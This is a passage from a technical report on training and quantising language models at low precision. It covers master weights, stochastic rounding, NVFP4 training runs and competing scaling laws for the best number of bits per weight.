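Plain rounding to 1 bit reduces the scores of all these models to about 25, so AF1 preserves a lot of accuracy. It took only 5.9 GPU hours for a model with 7 billion weights. But the losses at 1 bit are still large, especially on harder tasks. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-14B shrinks from 29.5 to 2.9 gigabytes, while its score falls from 94.8 to 64.7 on GSM8K and from 89.6 to 49.8 on HumanEval.

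For now, a smaller model with more bits per weight can be the better choice. Llama-3-8B at 2.5 bits scores 67.4 and needs about 2.5 gigabytes for its weights, if we count them all at that precision. Llama-3-70B at 1 bit scores 61.8 and needs almost 9 gigabytes.

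## Can a network be trained in low precision?

Developers now run most of the multiplications in training with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, and some language models work with weights that take only two or three values. But training also has to add up many tiny changes to the weights, which are lost when the weights are rounded to low precision. The published methods therefore keep a second, more precise copy of the weights until training ends, so a model "trained in 4 bits" has usually needed 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for part of the process.

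### Updates smaller than a step

A finished model is rounded once, whereas training changes every weight repeatedly. The 12-billion-weight model that NVIDIA trained for *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) went through about 1.7 million updates.

BF16 values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. Suppose a weight stored in BF16 is exactly 1 and a gradient descent update adds 0.001. The nearest BF16 value to 1.001 is 1, so the weight doesn't change. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 2, but it stays at 1 because each update is rounded away separately.

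Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. An update of 0.001 covers 12.8 per cent of the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the weight moves to 1.0078 with that probability and otherwise stays at 1. The average change is exactly 0.001. After a thousand updates, the weight is typically within 0.08 of 2.

Real updates are often too small to change a weight stored in BF16. NVIDIA used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one update, and lowered the learning rate from 0.00045 to 0.0000045 by the end of training. For a weight of 0.02, a plausible size in a language model, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so the last updates usually cover less than a twentieth of the gap. The gaps on a 4-bit grid are much larger. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and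 the largest is three times that, each gap is 0.0086, which is 19 times the highest learning rate and about 1,900 times the final one.

### A precise copy behind the rounded one

The usual solution is to keep a high-precision copy of the weights, called master weights, and apply the updates to it. At each training step, the program rounds the master weights, uses the rounded values in the forward and backward passes, and applies the resulting gradient to the master weights. A rounded weight changes only when small updates have added up enough to move its master weight past the halfway point between two allowed values.

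Li, De and colleagues, in *Training Quantized Nets* (2017), compared this with keeping only the rounded weights. If Q is the rounding, α the learning rate and g the gradient on a random batch of examples, the two rules are

rounded weights only: w ← Q(w − α g(w)),

master weights: w ← w − α g(Q(w)).

They first assumed a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. With stochastic rounding and no master weights, they could prove only that the loss gets within a certain distance of its minimum, and that distance is proportional to the step. With master weights, the remaining error depends on how quickly the curvature changes, and it vanishes if the loss is quadratic. However, this guarantee covers the master weights, and the rounded weights that people actually run can still have a higher loss.

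The difference is larger for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Suppose the step is 1, a weight is at 0, and each noisy gradient pushes it by either +3α or −α with equal probability, where α is the learning rate. With stochastic rounding and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight has a 15 per cent chance of jumping up and a 5 per cent chance of jumping down. At a learning rate of 0.01, the chances are 1.5 and 0.5 per cent. Three out of four jumps go the right way in both cases, so lowering the learning rate makes jumps rarer but doesn't reduce the share that go the wrong way.

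With a master weight and a learning rate of 0.01, the pushes average out before the rounded weight changes. The master weight drifts up to the boundary at 0.5 in about 50 updates and almost never reaches −0.5 first. Lowering the learning rate makes the choice of rounded weight more reliable, as it does in ordinary training.

Li and colleagues proved a general version of this for stochastic rounding. They also ran both methods for a million updates on a loss with one weight and three valleys. As they lowered the learning rate from 1 to 0.001, the method with a master weight settled on a minimum, while stochastic rounding kept wandering over a wide range. This is consistent with the earlier experiments they surveyed, in which stochastic rounding alone nearly matched 32-bit training with 16-bit weights but often did much worse with 3-bit weights.

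Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task, has the same problem. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models with weights in MXFP4. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* recommends converting the weights to BF16 so that gradients accumulate reliably, fine-tuning the model, and then using quantisation-aware training to return it to 4 bits.

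Training in 4 bits saves much more time than memory. In the 12-billion-weight model, NVIDIA kept the master weights, the gradients and Adam's two running averages in FP32. Together these need 16 bytes per weight, or 192 gigabytes, while the weights alone would take less than 7 gigabytes in NVFP4.

### A gradient for the rounding step

Rounding also makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere, because a slight change to a master weight usually doesn't change its rounded value. A zero gradient gives no direction for learning. The standard solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1. The program calculates the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it unchanged to the master weight.

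The four-weight node from the start of the report output 1.19 after rounding, but the correct output was 1.23. With the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the first weight, whose input is 2, is 2 × (1.19 − 1.23) × 2 = −0.16. At a learning rate of 0.01, the master weight rises from 0.31 to 0.3116, and the rounded weight stays at 0.28. Three updates later, the master weight is 0.3164. This is past 0.315, the midpoint between 0.28 and 0.35, so the rounded weight changes to 0.35.

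Now the node gives 1.33, which is too high, so the next update moves the master weight back below the boundary. If the other weights stay fixed, the rounded weight keeps switching between 0.28 and 0.35, because the ideal value of 0.30 isn't on the grid. In a real network the other weights also change, and they can compensate for the error. This is how quantisation-aware training improves on rounding after training, although the gradient it follows is not strictly correct.

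### Models trained for one bit or three values

The best-known models of this kind are Microsoft's BitNet family. In BitNet b1.58, introduced in 2024, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. The name comes from the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to encode a choice among three values. Multiplying by such a weight only requires adding, subtracting or skipping the input.

BitNet b1.58 sets its scale by the average absolute weight instead of the largest. If the master weights follow a bell curve, 31 per cent of them round to zero, compared with 87 per cent in the earlier example, which used the largest weight. Using the average clips large weights more, but the network can adapt to that during training. Microsoft reported that its models with up to 3 billion weights performed about as well as 16-bit ones, and in 2025 it published a 2-billion-weight version trained on 4 trillion tokens.

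Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *pQuant*. They trained 1-bit, ternary and 16-bit models from scratch, with 300 million to 2.6 billion weights, and concluded that 1-bit models are still clearly less accurate than 16-bit ones and gain less from added size.

Their explanation is that training at 1 bit makes all the weights about equally important. They estimated how much one layer's output depends on each weight. In a 16-bit LLaMA model, a few weights mattered far more than the rest, while a 1-bit BitNet model of the same size had almost no such weights. They therefore kept 4 or 5 per cent of the weights in 8 bits and the rest in 1 bit, and gave the 8-bit part more influence at the start of training so that the important weights would form there.

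Zhang and colleagues' model with 700 million weights matched a BitNet model with 1.3 billion. It uses about 1.3 bits per weight, so it also stores fewer bits in total. The extra precision of a few weights therefore seems to justify the storage it takes. The result is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the 8-bit part could help for other reasons. The models were also small and were trained on only 100 billion tokens, and the researchers were promoting their own design.

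PrismML (2026) claims much more for its Ternary Bonsai models, announced in April with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. The company says that every part of the network is ternary, including the embedding and output layers, and that each group of 128 weights shares an FP16 scale. This format should take 1.58 + 16/128 = 1.71 bits per weight. The largest model is 1.75 gigabytes, compared with 16.4 at 16 bits, which also works out at 1.71 bits per weight. The file size therefore supports the claim that no large part of the network has higher precision.

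The claims about quality are harder to assess. PrismML says that the models beat most leading full-precision models with similar numbers of weights, and that the largest scores 5 points more on average than its 1-bit Bonsai 8B. In Sukthanker and Cameron's independent tests, the company's 1-bit version of Qwen3-8B scored 25 points below the original on MATH-500. An average gain of 5 points wouldn't close that gap, although the gain on mathematics could be larger. PrismML hasn't published its training method, so we can't tell from these models how much precision the training needed.

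Google applied quantisation-aware training less aggressively to its Gemma 4 models in June 2026. Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* lists versions of five models, the largest with 31 billion weights. Only parts of the mobile version use 2 bits, and the smallest text-only model needs less than a gigabyte of memory. Google says that the quality is similar to BF16, but the article gives no scores. One of the four download formats contains the unrounded weights, which are ordinary 16-bit numbers trained to tolerate rounding. Users can round them with their own software.

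### Multiplying in 4 bits

Quantisation-aware training produces a smaller model but usually doesn't make training faster, because the multiplications still run at higher precision. Low-precision training is meant to save time by running them at lower precision. In 2020, IBM researchers proposed training with 4-bit numbers, and MIT Technology Review's *Tiny four-bit computers are now all you need to train AI* (2020) reported that this could cut training time and energy use more than sevenfold. NVIDIA has since done most of the multiplications in several large training runs at 4 bits.

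Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights. The backward pass multiplies the gradient of the layer's outputs by the weights to get the gradient for the previous layer, and by the inputs to get the gradient for the weights. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, rounding both matrices in each multiplication to NVFP4 in 84 per cent of the linear layers. It compared the model with a copy trained mostly in FP8.

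The loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 copy's for most of the training. The gap then grew to just over 1.5 per cent while the learning rate fell, which is also when Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw models become more sensitive to rounding. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the two models scored 62.58 and 62.62. Other scores ranged from 3.2 points below the FP8 copy's on a programming test to 3.7 points above it on school mathematics in several languages.

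But NVIDIA ran these tests in BF16, so while the scores show that 4-bit multiplications can train a good model, they don't measure how well that model works in 4 bits.

The choice of 4-bit format affected the loss. In a separate experiment with 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5 per cent higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and 2.5 per cent higher in MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match the loss of NVFP4.

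When NVIDIA used NVFP4 in every linear layer, training diverged, with the loss rising instead of falling. The last few layers caused the problem, and keeping the last four blocks in BF16 was enough to prevent it. As a precaution, NVIDIA kept ten of the 62 blocks in BF16 in its final recipe.

Another part of the recipe makes the forward and backward passes use the same weights. The backward pass reads the table of weights by columns instead of rows. If each scale covers 16 neighbours in a row in the forward pass but 16 in a column in the backward pass, the same weight can round to two different values. The gradient is then computed for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA gave each square of 16 by 16 weights a single scale, which removes the mismatch but makes an outlier affect 255 other weights instead of 15.

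### Why bias does more harm than random error

NVIDIA used stochastic rounding only for the gradients. It rounded the weights and activations to the nearest value, because errors affect the forward and backward passes differently.

The gradient for a weight is an average over many tokens. Suppose 10,000 tokens each contribute 0.2 steps. Rounding to the nearest step turns every contribution into zero, so the average is zero however many tokens there are. Stochastic rounding turns about a fifth of them into 1 and the rest into 0. This doubles the typical error in each contribution from 0.2 to 0.4 steps, but the average is about 0.2 steps, with a typical error of 0.004.

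Bias also builds up from layer to layer. If rounding shrinks the gradient by 1 per cent in each of 100 layers, only 37 per cent of it reaches the first layer. Independent random errors of 1 per cent per layer would add up to only about 10 per cent. Random errors push each update slightly off in a different direction, and later updates correct them, while a biased gradient keeps pushing the weights the wrong way.

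In the forward pass, the network predicts each token without averaging over other tokens, so the size of each error matters more than its bias. Rounding to the nearest value keeps the errors smallest. In NVIDIA's experiments, the 12-billion-weight model needed stochastic rounding for its gradients, but other numbers in the backward pass didn't benefit. NVIDIA also applied a random Hadamard transform, the rotation that post-training methods use to spread outliers, before the multiplication that produces the weight gradients.

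### Longer training runs and vanishing gradients

NVIDIA next used the recipe in mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a loss within 1 per cent of the BF16 loss for Nano, the smallest model in the family.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights trained on 25 trillion tokens. During training, the share of weight gradients that were exactly zero rose to 7 per cent. To find out why, NVIDIA's researchers trained the Nano model on 1 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in BF16. NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients. Many of the gradients it rounded to zero were tiny but nonzero in BF16. Some channels of weights had shrunk towards zero, and where they shared a 16 by 16 block with larger weights,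 the block's scale was too coarse to represent them.

The lost gradients seem to have done little harm. When NVIDIA switched Super to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens and trained it for another 1.6 trillion, the loss improved but the benchmark scores showed no lasting gain. NVIDIA therefore released the model from the run that used the NVFP4 recipe throughout.

The largest model in the family, Ultra, has 550 billion weights. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA copied the model at three points in its NVFP4 training and continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, this lowered the loss by less than 0.4 per cent compared with staying in NVFP4. Because the copies started from weights already trained in NVFP4, the switch to BF16 may not have removed all the extra loss caused by 4-bit training.

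Ultra's training began to diverge at about 8 trillion tokens because of the lost update described at the start of this section. NVIDIA had started adding up the gradients of the output layer in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Part of that gradient came from two extra prediction tasks, which counted for only 5 per cent each in the loss. Their contributions were so small next to the main gradient that they were lost to rounding in BF16. NVIDIA went back to an earlier copy of the model and returned to FP32 for these sums, and training became stable again.

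The loss rose again at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, so the 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, although training with it for 16 trillion tokens could have helped to make the network unstable. Going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early did help, so NVIDIA shortened the training to 20 trillion tokens.

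### Four bits forward and eight bits back

Thinking Machines Lab used 4-bit precision for less of the training of Inkling 2 Small, its November 2026 model. The model has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token (Tribune, *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*). The forward pass used NVFP4 in the expert layers, and the backward pass used MXFP8 with stochastic rounding, which reduces the bias in the gradients.

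In the lab's largest jobs, pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, ran 8 per cent faster than it did with MXFP8 throughout. The chip multiplies three times as fast in NVFP4 as in MXFP8, but the gain was modest because only the forward pass used NVFP4. The forward pass accounts for one of the three multiplications in a layer, which are about equally large. Making that one three times as fast would cut the total time by at most two ninths, a speed-up of 29 per cent, even if every layer used NVFP4 and the computers did nothing but multiply.

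The speed-up was 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and smaller weights save the most time when the model is writing text. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Scores rose almost identically during training in BF16 and in five low-precision set-ups, and the MXFP8 and NVFP4 versions wrote answers faster.

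### What "trained in 4 bits" means

| Model | What uses few bits | What uses more |
|---|---|---|
| pQuant | 95–96% of the weights (1 bit) | Other weights and activations (8 bits); copy of the weights during training (FP16); gradients and optimiser data (FP32) |
| Ternary Bonsai | All large parts of the network (1.58 bits) | Shared scales (FP16); training method unpublished |
| NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model | All three multiplications in 84% of linear layers (NVFP4) | Other linear layers (BF16); embedding, output layer and attention calculation (BF16 or FP32); master weights, gradients and optimiser data (FP32) |
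| Nemotron 3 Super | All three multiplications in most linear layers (NVFP4) | Last 15% of the network, embedding and attention projections (BF16); some other projections (MXFP8) |
| Inkling 2 Small | Forward pass in the expert layers (NVFP4) | Backward pass (MXFP8) |

These results show that most of the multiplications in a large network work well with about 4.5 bits per number, even during training. They don't show that a network can learn with only 4.5 bits of memory per weight, because NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model kept a 32-bit master copy of each weight. Including the gradient and Adam's two running averages, training used 128 bits per weight.

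The finished model doesn't need this extra precision if the forward pass used rounded weights throughout training. Zhang and colleagues discard the FP16 copy once training ends and keep only the low-bit weights. Thinking Machines Lab used the same number formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, so it could deliver a quantised model without a separate calibration step.

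A model pretrained in 4 bits may still need to be converted for a 4-bit release. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Super on a model it had pretrained in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, but made the 4-bit release by rounding the finished BF16 version and training the rounded model to imitate it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 4-bit release achieved a median of 99.62 per cent of the BF16 version's score across 36 benchmarks.

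## How do bits trade against parameters and training data?

Training a model with fewer bits per weight raises its loss about as much as removing some of the weights would, so developers can compensate by adding weights. Estimates of the best precision range from 8 bits to 1, largely because some researchers count the compute used in training and others count only the memory needed to run the finished model. Longer training can also make rounding damage a model more, but much of that effect seems to come from the learning rate rather than the amount of data.

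### The effective parameter count

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The usual form, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, is

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E,

where N is the number of weights (parameters), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become, because text is never fully predictable.

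Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this law. They trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, mostly with 30 to 220 million weights, and tested their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion weights and 26 billion training tokens. Their law treats a low-precision model as a smaller one. If the forward pass uses weights rounded to P bits, N weights do the work of

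N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

full-precision weights. This is the effective parameter count. The constant γ controls how quickly extra bits stop helping.

For the weights, the appendix gives γ = 2.6745 and an offset of 0.3037, which the formula above omits for simplicity. The offset's sign is unclear in the appendix, but only e^(0.3037 − P/γ) reproduces the paper's other results. At 4 bits the exponent is 0.3037 − 4/2.6745 = −1.19, and 1 − e^(−1.19) = 0.70, so a billion 4-bit weights count as 0.70 billion. Also rounding the activations and the cache adds two more factors of the same kind, each with its own constants.

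| Bits | Effective size of 1 billion weights, only weights rounded | Effective size, weights, activations and cache rounded | Previous column divided by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 billion | training often fails | – |
| 4 | 0.70 billion | 0.19 billion | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.90 billion | 0.74 billion | 0.106 |
| 8 | 0.93 billion | 0.83 billion | 0.103 |
| 16 | 1.00 billion | 0.99 billion | 0.062 |

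The differences in the first column of sizes correspond to small differences in loss. With the paper's constants, a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of about 3.05. Training with 8-bit weights adds 0.005, with 4-bit weights 0.03, and with 3-bit weights 0.05.

Activations cause most of the loss in the second column. At 4 bits, the factors are 0.70 for the weights, 0.33 for the activations and 0.83 for the cache. The activations' factor is so low partly because Kumar and colleagues gave each channel of weights its own scale but used a single scale for each tensor of activations, which makes outliers very damaging. When they gave the activations one scale per channel too, the activations were still harder to round than the weights. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants probably won't carry over to other set-ups.

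### Why 7 or 8 bits came out best

Suppose the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P, so that halving the bits halves the cost of each multiplication. If f is the share of the weights that counts, so that N_eff = f × N, then

cost = N × D × P = N_eff × D × (P / f).

The loss depends only on N_eff and D, so the best precision for a given budget is the one with the largest f/P, shown in the last column of the table. This ratio peaks between 7 and 8 bits. It doesn't depend on the budget, so under this law the best precision is the same for small and large training runs.

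At 16 bits, most of the compute goes to bits that hardly improve the model. At 4 bits, a model would need about five times as many weights to make up for the rounding. Kumar and colleagues also trained models of 220 million to 1.6 billion weights with equal compute, in floating-point formats from 4 to 32 bits. The loss was again lowest near 7 or 8 bits.

The recommendation changes if the developer has already chosen the number of weights, as companies do when they plan a family of models in standard sizes. A larger budget then allows more data but no more weights, so the shortage of effective weights becomes the main problem, and only higher precision can reduce it. The best precision therefore rises with the logarithm of the budget.

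### What a missing bit costs after training

For models trained in 16 bits and rounded afterwards, Kumar and colleagues fitted a separate formula:

rise in loss = C × (D^γD / N^γN) × e^(−P/γpost).

The fitted γpost is 0.5907, so removing one bit multiplies the damage by e^(1/0.5907), or about 5.4. Under the curvature argument, removing one bit should quadruple the damage, which would make γpost 1/ln 4, or about 0.72.

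Part of the difference comes from the integer grid, whose squared step grows 4.6-fold from 5 to 4 bits and 5.4-fold from 4 to 3. The curvature approximation may also start to fail at 3 bits.

Models trained in low precision degraded less when Kumar and colleagues rounded them further. Training with rounding noise makes a network tolerate more of it, but the smaller effective parameter count makes the network more fragile. The first effect was larger in their experiments.

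### More data, more damage

The other constants in the formula are γD = 0.51 and γN = 0.34, so the damage grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and is smaller in larger models. Doubling the data increases the damage by 42 per cent.

Meanwhile, each extra token improves the unrounded model by less than the one before. Eventually the added damage from rounding outweighs the improvement, and further training makes the rounded model worse. For a model with 30 million weights, the constants imply that this happens at about 5 billion tokens with 3-bit rounding and 29 billion with 4-bit. With 8-bit rounding, it would take an unrealistic amount of data. Kumar and colleagues saw the reversal in the runs with the most tokens per weight.

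They suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. They also mention that the curvature of the loss tends to rise during training, but they call this whole discussion speculative.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports nearly the same pattern in models that other people had trained. The team took the Pythia models, a public family whose developers saved many intermediate versions, and used six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion weights. For each size they rounded 20 versions, with up to 206 billion tokens of training, to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. Their fitted law is

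rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967).

The exponent for data is almost the same as Kumar and colleagues'. Removing a bit also has a similar effect, 4.9-fold from 4 bits to 3, but under this formula the effect grows to 9.3-fold from 3 bits to 2.

The team used the law to predict how well future models would tolerate rounding. Rounding weights to 4 bits would raise the loss by 0.2 nats for a model with 7 billion weights trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, or one with 70 billion weights trained on 17 trillion. They expected rounding to 2 or 3 bits to severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

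They explain the pattern by how much the weights move during training. Early on, the weights change a lot between saved versions, so the network has to work over a wide range of values. Late in training they barely move, and rounding pushes them outside the range they have recently covered.

### Data or learning rate?

A low learning rate would also make the weights move less. Pythia's learning rate fell during training, so the versions trained on more data also had lower learning rates, and the experiment can't separate the effects of data and learning rate.

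Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, who found that rounding error in SmolLM3 rose sharply when the learning rate fell, tested this directly. They trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate. At six points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, they copied the model, lowered the learning rate to finish training the copy, and then rounded it to 4 bits. All six copies had similar damage, whereas Kumar and colleagues' exponent predicts 2.9 times as much in the last copy as in the first.

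They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with models of 70 and 160 million weights. With the original cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run, the damage from rounding again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The unrounded models could also reach a lower loss with this second schedule.

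Kumar and colleagues had tried a different schedule, in which the learning rate declines linearly, and found that more data still increased the damage. But this schedule too lowers the learning rate throughout the run, and they tested it only on a model with 30 million weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 70-million-weight model also became more fragile with more data. The two sets of results are compatible if extra data itself has an effect, strongest in very small models, and the learning rate accounts for much of the remaining damage.

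A larger model provides a rough check on both formulas. Kumar and colleagues put Llama-3-8B at about 2,000 training tokens per weight, or 16 trillion tokens. For a model that size rounded to 4.26 bits, their formula predicts that loss will rise by 0.26 nats, and the Pythia formula predicts 0.29. Malinovskii and colleagues measured a rise of 0.05 on Llama 3.1 8B. Their better rounding method must explain some of the gap, but predictions about five times the measured value are a poor basis for forecasts about models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

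The learning rate probably affects rounding error through the curvature of the loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained the 160-million-weight model and estimated the trace of the Hessian, the measure of curvature in the formula for rounding damage, along the way. The trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell, as did the rounding error.

Developers can therefore reduce the damage from rounding without using less data. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the higher rate produced better low-bit models, though their loss before rounding was similar. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also helped, though less. In another experiment, they kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights from several recent points in the run. The averaged model was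 worse at full precision than models whose learning rate was lowered at the end of training, but better than all of them after rounding to 3 bits.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how much accuracy a model loses at low precision. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared several optimisers in 4-bit quantisation-aware training at 20 tokens per weight. Their ranking differed from the full-precision ranking at almost every model size, and models trained with Shampoo lost the least accuracy.

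### Four bits for weights and activations

The estimate of 7 or 8 bits assumed a simple rounding method. Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *QuEST*, which lowered the best precision to about 4 bits for both weights and activations.

QuEST first applies a Hadamard transform, the rotation that spreads outliers. It then picks the scale that minimises the mean squared error for a bell curve, instead of fitting the grid to the largest value. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient through every rounded value alike, even one clipped far from its original. QuEST instead ignores the gradient wherever the rounding error exceeds half a step. It does this after the rotation, which mixes the weights, so each original weight still receives some gradient.

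Panferov and colleagues trained models with 30 to 800 million weights at precisions from 1 to 8 bits. They report that their 4-bit models were more accurate than BF16 models that took up almost four times as much memory. Training remained stable even with 1-bit weights and activations, whereas Kumar and colleagues' runs with 3-bit activations often diverged.

The comparison doesn't account for training computation. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per weight, so at equal memory a 4-bit model had four times as many weights and training tokens as a BF16 model, and training it took 16 times as many multiplications. Panferov and colleagues say they assume training computation isn't the limiting factor, which is reasonable for a company that trains a model once and runs it for years.

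### One bit at fixed memory

In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) asked which precision is best when only the memory for the weights is limited. They rounded the weights but not the activations, and let the allowed values be unevenly spaced. They chose these values with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each weight to its nearest value and moves each value to the average of the weights assigned to it. They did this once, after 1,000 training steps in BF16, and then kept the values fixed. Each block of 64 weights shared a 16-bit scale, so a "1-bit" weight took 1.25 bits.

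One study fitted the effective parameter count to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights and concluded that the lowest precision is best at fixed memory. But it used the formula without an offset, which gives that result whatever the value of γ. At fixed memory, the effective parameter count is then proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, where P is the number of bits per weight, and this always falls as P rises.

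The better evidence comes from three larger models that each need about 7.8 gigabytes of memory. The smallest was trained on 150 billion tokens, and the other two used equivalent training recipes.

| | 4 billion weights, 16 bits | 12 billion weights, 4 bits | 31 billion weights, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight in the rounded layers | 16 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Effective size according to their law | 4.0 billion | 8.7 billion | 9.7 billion |
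| MMLU | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.9 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| GSM8K | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Tokens per second for one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |

Both low-bit models beat the 16-bit model on all 12 benchmarks. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of the 12, often narrowly. The large gain therefore came from going from 16 bits to 4, and going down to 1 bit added only a small gain and made the model slower. The embedding and output layers stayed in BF16, so the whole 1-bit model averages about 2 bits per weight.

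The 31-billion-weight model also took nearly eight times as many multiplications to train as the smallest, if all three models were trained on the same number of tokens. It would then have been trained on only about five tokens per weight, compared with about 2,000 for Llama-3-8B. Whether 1-bit weights would keep their lead at 2,000 tokens per weight is unknown.

### Errors that more training doesn't remove

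All these laws treat rounding as a loss of effective weights, which a large enough model can make up for. Kim, Saha and colleagues argued in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (October 2026) that some of the damage from rounding remains no matter how large the model and its training data become.

They illustrate this with a single weight w, a loss of (w − 1/4)², and whole numbers as the only allowed values. The best choice is 0, with a loss of 1/16. When training uses a master weight, the rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 instead of settling at 0. The switching weight in the earlier four-weight node behaves similarly. The average loss is 3/16, and neither more steps nor a lower learning rate reduces it.

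Their law is

L = (A(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B(ρ_D·D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E.

Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of weights through ρ_N, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data through ρ_D. The two ε terms are the permanent errors, one from each pass.

Kim and colleagues trained 375 combinations of model size, data and number format, with up to 910 million weights and 35.8 billion tokens. They fitted the law to the smaller models and used it to predict the loss of the largest. Its typical error was 0.059 per cent, against 0.076 per cent for the best earlier law, which has no ε terms. On another team's published runs, the error fell from 0.386 to 0.096 per cent. Across all their tests, leaving out ε_f tripled the mean squared error, while leaving out ε_b hardly changed it, so the evidence for a permanent error is much stronger for the forward pass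 than for the backward pass.

If low precision adds a permanent error, the best precision depends on the compute budget. Suppose 4-bit training is fast enough to cut the reducible part of the loss by 5 per cent, but adds a permanent 0.01 nats. In a small run with 1 nat still to gain, the speed removes 0.05 nats, so the loss falls by 0.04 overall. In a large run with only 0.1 nats left, the speed removes just 0.005 nats, so the loss rises by 0.005 overall.

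If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, then under Kim and colleagues' law the forward pass should switch from 4 to 8 bits at about 10^20 operations. That is roughly the compute needed to train a billion weights on 17 billion tokens in BF16. The backward pass should also switch by about 5 × 10^22 operations, enough to train 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The second figure is about 250 times the compute of their largest run, so it depends heavily on a small term measured in small models.

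NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight NVFP4 model took about 14 times as much compute again to train. Its loss was slightly higher than the FP8 copy's, which is consistent with a permanent error, but the two had about the same benchmark scores. Such an error may therefore be real but too small to matter to users.

Kim and colleagues also recommend switching the backward pass to 4 bits before the forward pass. The backward pass takes two thirds of the computation, and they estimate that using 4 bits there causes about half as much permanent error as in the forward pass. Thinking Machines Lab did the opposite with Inkling 2 Small. That choice makes more sense in reinforcement learning, because the model uses only the forward pass to generate answers.

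### Why the answers differ

| Study | What it rounds | What it limits | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights, activations and cache, in the forward pass | Training computation | 7 to 8 bits |
| Panferov and colleagues | Weights and activations, in the forward pass | Memory, with data growing with the number of weights | About 4 bits |
| Maskey and colleagues | Weights, in the forward pass | Memory for the weights | 1 bit |
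| Kim and colleagues | Both passes | Training computation at given chip speeds | 4 bits for small budgets, rising to 8 |

The choice of what to round and which resource to limit can by itself produce most of this spread. If we use Kumar and colleagues' constants for the weights alone and limit only memory, the effective size per bit is 0.062 at 16 bits, 0.116 at 8, 0.174 at 4 and 0.186 at 3. The best precision they tested would then be 3 bits instead of 7 or 8, with the same rounding method. Better methods, like those in QuEST and *1-Bit Wonder*, lower the best precision further.

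The best precision also depends on whether the network can adapt to the rounding. In a preliminary calculation for models rounded only after training, Kumar and colleagues found that the best precision rises with the memory available. In the earlier AF1 results, a small Llama model at 2.5 bits beat a much larger one at 1 bit, so the lowest precision isn't always best when rounding follows training. Maskey and colleagues' 1-bit model was competitive with a smaller 4-bit one because it had trained with 1-bit weights almost from the start.

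## How much information does a weight hold?

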